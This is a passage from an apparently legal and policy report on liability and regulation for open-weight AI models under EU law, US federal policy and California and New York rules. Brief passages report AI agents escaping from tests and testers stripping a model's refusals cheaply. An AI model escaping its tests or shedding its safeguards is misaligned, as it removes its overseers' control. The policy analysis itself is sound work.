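Laboratories that give away weights to attract customers for paid services are harder to classify. The Directive treats software as commercial if the supplier charges a price or, in most cases, takes personal data in exchange. It is unclear about free weights that earn the supplier a profit from something else. Under the AI Act guidelines, a developer can sell optional services and still qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, but the Commission says the guidelines apply to no other law. A court could therefore treat a release as commercial under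 the Directive even if it qualifies for the Act's exemption. A court might also decide that weights released without their training code are not open-source software, because the Directive describes such software as having openly shared source code.

The Directive mainly holds manufacturers liable, including anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is therefore too broad in stating that deployers of modified models bear product liability under the Directive. The Directive's test for a substantial modification is whether the change creates or increases a hazard, which suits AI better than counting operations. The Dublin bank might be a manufacturer because it built its own assistant, though a bank that bought a finished one normally would not be.

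The customer could not recover her €9,000 under the Directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a pharmacy's AI assistant recommended a dose that injured a patient, the patient could claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves.

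#### What courts and authorities have decided

The best-known European decisions of 2025 concern copyright and privacy. In November the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies inside the models' parameters. Those models were closed, but if other courts apply the Munich court's reasoning to published weights, every site that hosts a model containing memorised lyrics might be distributing the songs. Both rulings could be appealed.

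A developer may remain liable for a copyright violation even after correcting it. In the American case over Anthropic's use of books, the judge wrote that buying a copy afterwards "will not absolve it of liability for the theft". *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes this ruling and finds that courts and policymakers mostly hold developers responsible for copyright. It found no way of enforcing copyright against deployers. This gap spares small companies, which have few resources to check how someone else trained a model, but it also gives them little reason to ask.

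Privacy authorities have acted against online services, which are easier to act against than published weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. In June Berlin's authority reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful. People in both places could still download DeepSeek's R1 model and run it on their own machines.

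An American case came closer to the situation of a laboratory whose model ends up in someone else's product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue both the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service she blamed for her son's death, and Google, which she said had supplied part of the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. The technology was closed, but a victim could make the same argument against a laboratory that had published its model's weights.

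In November 2026 Tse and colleagues still considered it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The original laboratory's liability for an open model would depend largely on whether such laws treat it as the developer of a version that someone else altered.

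### What hosting platforms accept as their duty

Platforms that host models generally agree to act on complaints, but they do not vouch for the models. Hugging Face's terms make users responsible for what they upload. The site bans some material, such as sexual content involving children, and can remove a model after a report. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, went further in May 2025 and banned models made to depict real people.

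EU law takes a similar approach. A host is generally not liable for illegal files until it knows about them. It must then act promptly, but governments cannot require it to monitor everything it stores. A model does not become illegal just because someone has removed its refusals, so a host may have no duty to delete it. Deletion also has limited effect, since *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that altered models persist through copies on other accounts and sites.

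Platforms can do more before people download a model. Hugging Face lets developers require users to share contact details or wait for approval. Nihill's *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks* describes a report by the Institute for Security and Technology that recommended such requirements to give developers some traceability.

Tse and colleagues see identity checks and monitoring by hosts and deployers as the main controls left after release. A site that only distributes files can check who downloads a model, but not what they do with it. A company that runs the model for customers can check who uses it and what they do with it. The attacker in the Korean bank breaches probably used a reseller, which could have made the same checks.

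#### California's attempt to divide the work

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative AI to put hidden labels in the images, video and sound their systems produce. The original version also required developers to revoke the contract of any licensee they knew had removed the labelling (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are designed to be permanent and irrevocable. Kühn (2026) replied in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that the four had misdescribed how free-software licences work, and that the models in question were not free software anyway.

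The state changed the rule on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the new procedure:

1. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it breaks the law, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee.
2. A licensee that receives notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and offering it, and must report what it did.
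3. If the licensee does not report back, or admits that it did neither, the developer must tell the state's attorney general.

A faulty version could stay in use for a week after the developer learned of it, but someone would at least be responsible at each stage. The developer does not have to look for violations, so the procedure does little to address anonymous downloads. It would not have helped the bank's customer either, because the law concerns labels on generated media.

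From January 2027, platforms that offer weights for download must also not knowingly host systems that do not add the labels. The September amendment removed an exemption for systems with up to a million monthly users, so the ban will affect small models too. Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove the labelling from an open model, and a platform may prefer not to investigate if its duty begins only when it knows that a system does not add labels.

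### Proposals for sharing responsibility

The main proposals would have different effects on the invented case:

| Proposal | Main rule | Effect on the bank case |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust safe harbour | Laboratories may cooperate on security if they publish tested models on a schedule | Does not change who pays |
| Liability safe harbour | Developers that pass set tests get protection from some lawsuits | Protects the laboratory; the firm and the bank remain exposed |
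| Liability by component | Each party answers for the part it made or changed | Divides the cost among the laboratory, the firm and the bank |
| Duties on hosts and deployers | Those who distribute or use a model must check it and act on warnings | Puts most of the burden on the platform and the bank |

#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from legal penalties if it meets set conditions. In October 2026, Gupta, Fuller and Speer proposed one in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. It would protect companies from antitrust law, but not from claims by victims. American laboratories have asked Congress for permission to cooperate against security threats, including Chinese rivals copying their models. In return, Gupta and his co-authors want the laboratories to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule.

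A schedule could press laboratories to publish models they cannot take back. To address this, the proposal would require each model to pass independent risk evaluations first. The protection this gives depends on what the evaluators test. If they examined only the original model, they would have missed the weakness that the firm in Lyon introduced.

Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, raised the idea of a safe harbour from liability, tied to certification and testing. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, call limits on ordinary liability "a risky bet" under uncertainty. A developer that might have to pay for unforeseen harm has a reason to look for dangers that official tests don't cover, and has less reason to do so once a certificate protects it.

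Supporters can reply that a university cannot insure itself against everything strangers might do with its model, and that requiring it to do so may lead it to publish nothing. A narrower safe harbour could cover harm caused by other people's modifications while leaving the developer liable for faults present at release, or for dangers it knowingly concealed.

#### Liability by component

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that policymakers should consider data, model files, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure separately. If courts applied this approach to liability, a laboratory would answer for its weights and instructions, a firm for its fine-tuning, and a bank for letting an assistant built on the model make payments unchecked.

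The theft could not have happened without all three failures, and a customer could hardly prove how much each contributed. The law could let her recover her whole loss from one company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. If a court then put 20% of the blame on the laboratory, 30% on the firm and 50% on the bank, they would pay €1,800, €2,700 and €4,500.

Liability by component might also discourage disclosure, since a laboratory that publishes its data gives lawyers more to examine. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court can presume that its product was defective.

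#### Duties on hosts and deployers

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that each party's duties should match what it knows and controls. His example is a California law that requires operating systems to ask users' ages. Volunteers who maintain free operating systems often have no user accounts through which to ask, so the state exempted software that people may freely copy, change and pass on. Companies that do have accounts must still comply.

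By that standard, the bank should answer for its payment system and the platform for ignoring a warning, while the laboratory would have few duties after release. In Tech Policy Press in August 2026, MacCarthy objected to exempting open models, arguing that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. The laboratory knew its model best and had the last chance to change it for everyone. It could also have foreseen that businesses would fine-tune the model and that this might weaken the model's defences.

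Slater's principle can accommodate much of this objection, because a laboratory has full control until release. The law could hold the laboratory responsible for risks it could foresee at that point, and afterwards require it only to pass on warnings and publish fixes. A rule based on what companies know also needs a way to stop them from staying ignorant, such as a public address for complaints and a deadline for answering them.

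The hardest case is when an anonymous criminal runs an altered model at home and tricks a victim into handing over her savings. No bank will refund her, and the platform may have had no warning. She could recover money only from the laboratory, and a court would have to decide whether publishing the weights was careless, given what the laboratory knew at the time and what the criminal could have done without them.

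## How the EU AI Act weighs openness

The EU's AI Act applies before anyone is harmed, whereas a court considers a laboratory's decision to publish weights only afterwards. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have duties as soon as a model is available in the EU, and these duties are lighter if they release the model as open source. The reasoning is that outsiders can already get much of the information in the paperwork from a public model. But providers of the most capable models have the same duties however they release them.

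The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a working test for whether a model is general-purpose. Its training must have used more than 10²³ operations, which is typical for a model with a billion parameters, and it must generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that does one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the rules even if its training exceeded that threshold.

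### Three conditions for the exemption

To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free licence, must not charge for it in any form, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use.

A licence is free if it lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The provider may ask for credit and may require people to share altered versions on similar terms. The Commission would reject a licence that allows only research, forbids redistribution, or makes businesses seek a further licence once they reach a certain number of users.

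The Commission lets providers forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and treats users fairly. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows no such bans. Elsewhere in the guidelines, though, the Commission expects a licence to allow use "without any restrictions" apart from those on credit and sharing, so a developer that bans all military use, for example, can't be sure of keeping the exemption.

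The rule on money covers more than the price of a download. Developers may sell optional support or a premium version. They lose the exemption if they let academics use the model free but charge businesses, if the model works only with a paid service, or if people can access it only through a website that shows paid advertisements.

Collecting personal data also counts as charging, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. This affects developers who follow the CNIL's suggestion to ask for contact details before a download. They can probably keep the exemption if they use the details only to check who is downloading the model or to warn people about a security flaw, but they lose it if they add the details to a marketing list.

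The information on use has to cover the model's inputs and outputs, what it can and cannot do, and what someone needs to build it into a product. It does not have to cover the training data or the training code.

### Which duties fall away and which stay

*What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, goes through the duties one by one. The table adds the duties specific to models with systemic risk.

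| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
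| Testing for systemic risks, reducing them, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

The exemption saves a model's developer work but can make compliance harder for firms that build on the model. Suppose a firm builds a tool for screening job applicants. The Act will require it to document the tool thoroughly, and to do that it needs to know how the underlying model was trained. The firm can look this up for Olmo but not for gpt-oss, and OpenAI doesn't have to explain it to the firm if gpt-oss qualifies for the exemption.

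The copyright duty includes respecting website owners' opt-outs from data mining. The Commission kept this duty and the summary for open-source models because, it observes, a free licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

#### The training-data summary

Developers have to write the summary on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have to list the main datasets and the kinds of source they used. For text collected from the web, they have to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list.

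A national newspaper could probably tell from this whether a developer had copied its site, but someone with a small blog probably couldn't. The housing charity whose chatbot misinforms Welsh tenants might learn that the developer had used a Welsh government website, but it would not learn whether the pages were up to date or how heavily English documents outnumbered them.

Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. If they no longer have some of the information, they may leave it out, but must say so and explain why.

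### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

Publishing a model can replace some documents about it, since people can examine the model instead, but it does nothing to stop an attacker from using the model. The Act therefore gives no exemption to open models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

To identify such models, officials start by looking at the computing used in training. The European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a hundred times the level at which a model counts as general-purpose.

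The procedure works like this:

1. The developer estimates the computing before the main training run starts. If the total will exceed 10²⁵, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. It may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, for instance because its test results will be well below those of the leading models. The duties continue while the Commission considers this.
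3. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the number of parameters, test results and the number of business users in the EU.

At the second step, the Commission does not accept the argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards. This is sensible, particularly for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

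Early notification is also more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. The Commission may learn of a model months before anyone can download it, while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. But the Act does not require the developer to wait for permission, so the Commission would have to act quickly.

Some of the extra duties are awkward for a model that is already public. Developers must protect the model from theft, which is pointless once they have published it. They must also keep assessing its risks while it is in use, although they can't see what people do with private copies. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models addresses this by encouraging developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models.

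#### Counting to 10²⁵

Developers can estimate the computing from the model's size and training data, or from the time their chips were running. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used in training. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the total was:

2,100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

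That is less than a third of the threshold. The true figure could be higher, because developers must also count the computing used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, including any data they discarded.

When one model learns from another's answers, the developer of the new model counts the computing that produced the answers, but not the computing that trained the older model. Suppose the new model trains on a trillion tokens written by a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10²³ operations, or 4% of the threshold. Even if the older model took 10²⁶ operations to train, none of them count. A developer could therefore give a model below the threshold many of the abilities of one far above it. The Commission would then have to notice the new model and designate it.

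### The separate exemption for open-source systems

AI systems, meaning models with other parts added, such as a user interface, have their own exemption if they are free and open-source. It exempts them from the whole Act, but it does not cover the uses that the Act regulates most closely, which is why Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it "surprisingly limited".

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited systems, or those with transparency obligations. An open-source program that sorts holiday photographs is therefore exempt, but one that ranks job applicants is not, because it is high-risk. An open-source chatbot must still disclose to users that they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry no duties under the Act anyway, so the exemption makes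 little practical difference.

The limits on prohibited systems matter more since the EU amended the Act in 2026. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The ban includes open-source systems. But it applies only to systems, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeat the Act's position that a model alone is not a system. Someone who uploads only the weights of an image generator might therefore escape the ban, but would fall under it if they added a simple app.

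### Three releases put to the test

The conditions give different results for a fully open research model, a small open-weight model with a restrictive licence, and an open-weight model near the frontier.

| Release | Free licence, no charge? | Required information public? | Above 10²⁵ operations? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (Ai2) | Yes | Yes, with data and code as well | No, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Exempt |
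| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | No | Largely | No, about 7 × 10²³ | Not exempt |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | No, if its terms resemble K3's | Largely | Probably | Not exempt |

#### Olmo 3.1

Ai2 released Olmo free of charge under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training compute was about 12% of the systemic-risk threshold. Ai2 therefore does not have to provide the technical documentation or appoint a European representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Publishing the data itself does not replace the summary, which must follow a set template.

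The Act may not cover Olmo at all. Under the Act, a developer places a model on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, and Olmo's developer, Ai2, is a non-profit. While drafting the guidelines, the Commission dropped several research models by non-commercial groups from its examples because it thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. It did not say that every such model is outside the Act.

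#### Llama 3.1

Meta published Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024. Anyone can download it, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate licence from Meta. Few companies are that large, but the Commission gives a limit on monthly users as an example of a term that disqualifies a licence, and it doesn't say how many businesses the term has to affect.

Meta therefore has to prepare the full documentation, but it has until August 2027 because it released the model before the rules applied. The Commission's reading is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "free and open-source" means in the Act. Meta could argue there that the model is free for practically everyone.

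#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The licence for Kimi K3 requires larger companies that sell access to the model to reach an agreement with Moonshot. The Commission treats a charge for use above a certain scale as monetisation, so K3 fails both the licence and monetisation conditions for the Act's open-source exemption. K3.1 Pro has its own licence. If that licence keeps the same terms, K3.1 Pro fails for the same reasons, and Moonshot has to provide the documentation whether or not the model poses a systemic risk.

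A model's parameter count does not settle whether it poses systemic risk. The Act sets no parameter threshold, although Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, gives one of 70 billion. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion and uses 32 billion at a time. If K3.1 Pro uses 60 billion, its training would have crossed the Act's compute threshold at about 28 trillion tokens, or at about 17 trillion if it uses 100 billion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so K3.1 Pro is probably over the threshold.

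Moonshot can't avoid this by counting only the training it added after K3. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's development, so it adds together the computing used for K3 and K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot could still argue that its model is not among the most advanced, since Raschka puts it 93 days behind the leading closed models. The Commission might reply that K3.1 Pro did as well as Claude Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests. The Commission has deliberately left open how far a model can trail the leaders before it stops being one of "the most advanced", because it expects the level to rise.

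### Does the exemption reward open-washing?

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who also created the European Open Source AI Index, raised this objection in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024). They compared more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness. Developers called many of these generators open source but released little more than the weights, and they often withheld information about the training data.

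Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared that the Act would encourage open-washing. If the law defines openness mainly by the licence, a company can publish a model's weights on suitable terms, call the model open source and avoid questions about how it was made. They would rather judge openness by several components, each of which can be more or less open.

The guidelines, published a year later, address part of the objection. Developers that use licences like Meta's or Moonshot's do not get the exemption, whatever they call their models. The Commission also agrees that releasing a model under a free licence may reveal little about its training data, which is why the summary and the copyright policy remain compulsory.

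But the central complaint still holds. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained gpt-oss, yet it can probably claim the same exemption as Ai2, which published everything. The authorities may even know less about gpt-oss than about a closed model of the same size, because the closed model's developer has to document how it trained and tested the model. The Commission can demand information from either developer, but OpenAI would not need to have the documents ready.

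Developers gain fairly little from open-washing, though. They save the cost of some documents and perhaps a representative, but they get no relief from copyright law. If a model is above the systemic-risk threshold, where the largest companies compete, its developer gets no relief at all. The incentive is probably strongest for companies outside the EU with mid-sized models.

Lawmakers could remove most of it by exempting a developer from the technical documentation only if it has published the same information. Ai2 would have little extra to do, and OpenAI would have to choose between publishing more and writing the documents. The Act also doesn't stop a company that fails the test from advertising its model as open source.

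### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any company with a turnover below €500 million therefore faces a limit of €15 million, which could ruin a start-up that gives its models away.

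The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The cases that have drawn public attention involve companies best known for closed models. After AI agents escaped from tests over the summer, a Commission spokesman said officials were in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the incidents in October. No fine or restriction on an open-weight model had become public by early December.

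The Office has few people for this work, with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Office can get some outside help. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with AI developers can report them confidentially. But a company that builds on an exempt model can't complain that it received no documentation, because the developer didn't have to provide any.

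#### Developers with no European office

The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world if their models are available in the EU, and uploading weights to a public site where people in the EU can download them is enough. Moonshot published K3's weights six days before the Commission's powers began, but this did not earn it extra time to comply, which is given only for models released before August 2025.

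A developer that does not qualify for the exemption, such as Moonshot, must appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. Article 54 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the representative to resign and tell the AI Office if they have reason to think the developer is breaking the rules. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, expects the authorities to restrict or prohibit the model if the developer continues to have no representative.

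A developer can also clearly exclude the EU in its licence terms. If a company then builds the model into a product for the European market, that company takes on the provider's duties. The developer probably could not also claim the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes the EU is not free and open-source.

The Commission would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no property in the EU. It can put more pressure on the developer through its European customers, whose number is growing. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product software. A manufacturer of that size is unlikely to rely on a model that the Commission has told its developer to withdraw.

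Withdrawing a model would have much less effect on people who already have the files. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. If the Commission recalled K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could do little more than take down its own copy and stop serving European customers.

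#### What changed in 2026

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the rules on open models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks amended passages, marks none in the exemption for open models. The 10²⁵ threshold is also unchanged.

The changes to the rules for systems matter more to open-source developers. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU postponed the requirements for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. The developer of a free program that ranks job applicants therefore has another year before the high-risk rules apply. The Commission can change the threshold for systemic risk sooner than that, because the Act doesn't require a new law for it.

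## How the United States, China and other countries weigh openness

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Developers don't need permission to publish weights, and publishing them neither adds to nor reduces their federal duties. The federal government influences open models mainly through presidential orders, export rules and its purchasing decisions. Officials can change these much faster than the EU can amend a law.

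### Federal policy since 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded weights anyone could download. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and had not replaced it by August 2026, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

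The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made support for open models official policy. TBPN Digest's *White House releases AI action plan shifting from safety-first to growth* (2025) describes a plan that focused mainly on growth and international competition and also aimed to give start-ups better access to computing power. The government hoped that people abroad would build on American models instead of Chinese ones.

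#### The order of June 2026

The administration then turned to testing powerful models before release. On 21 May 2026 President Trump declined to sign a draft order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). He signed a revised version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a voluntary procedure:

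1. The government measures models' hacking abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

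The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or mention open weights. The procedure would suit open-weight models well, because the weeks before publication are a developer's last chance to decide against releasing the weights.

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power against a closed developer, Anthropic. The Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

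#### Sanctions considered and set aside

After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, lists the other options as a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

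Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against these measures, and the July open letter made their case publicly. The administration set the measures aside for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

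#### Open models left out of the review

On 4 August officials showed AI companies the framework for the voluntary review. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The review excludes open models, and the framework does not restrict them after release.

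The government has not published the framework. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) links to a report that the White House had withheld a seven-page version in a lawsuit seeking its release. Accounts of the exemption therefore come from people who attended briefings or spoke to those who did, and the accounts differ. According to Hess (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026), the exemption covers open-weight models made by American companies. Officials told the industry that they might later extend the review to open models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026), and a week later they were reportedly preparing to include powerful ones (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026).

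Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, thought the exemption might help Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, replied that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

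Hoefer is right about Moonshot, which has little reason to volunteer, but the exemption also covers American developers that might have cooperated. These developers can't run the NSA's classified tests themselves, so a company like OpenAI could publish a successor to gpt-oss without learning what the government would have found.

### Bills before Congress

A draft bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the US government identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models by querying them. The government would then consider sanctions, through either the Commerce Department's blacklist or a 1977 law on economic emergencies (Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US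 edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

The No Adversarial AI Act would keep AI models from countries designated as foreign adversaries off federal computer systems. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security took the narrower step of ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems (House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

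These proposals would leave American developers free to publish weights. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### California and New York

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Neither act exempts open models. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) observes that many regulatory frameworks likewise do not yet distinguish open-weight from closed models.

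California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It treats a model as deployed once others can use, change or copy it, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The developer must then publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and explain how it protects weights it has not released. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours.

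These laws require developers to disclose how they handle risk, but set no level of danger above which weights must stay private. The reporting duty is also less useful once a model runs on other people's computers.

The computing threshold in California's law probably excludes most open-weight models. By the usual formula, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach it, more than four times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Training gpt-oss took about 3% of the threshold amount. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably below the threshold too, even though it matched Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests.

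Congress may override some of these rules. In June the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

### The House investigation of Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, House Republicans John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee on homeland security, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They announced the report under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

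Their staff requested documents and briefings from three companies, which they called "illustrative, not exhaustive":

- **Airbnb**, the short-term rental platform, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls.
- **DoorDash**, the food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families to uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation.
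- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

#### The five findings

The House Homeland Security Committee has published the full report, and Bot Mutiny gives many of the figures behind its findings:

1. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models.
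2. Low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance attract these companies, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. The best American one came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese models.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models. In September the NSA and two other agencies reported that six leading Chinese developers had distilled them on an industrial scale. American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories.
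4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and its developers have begun to charge for some commercial uses.
5. The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave. For about $4,400, testers cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The evidence for widespread use is strong because two of the companies described it themselves. The download figure is weaker evidence, since one company can download a model many times and people outside the United States use the same site. The test of Z.AI's refusals shows a danger that all open-weight models share, including American ones such as gpt-oss. Banning Chinese models would not remove that danger, although it might reduce the risk of hidden political bias or insecure code.

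#### What the chairmen recommend

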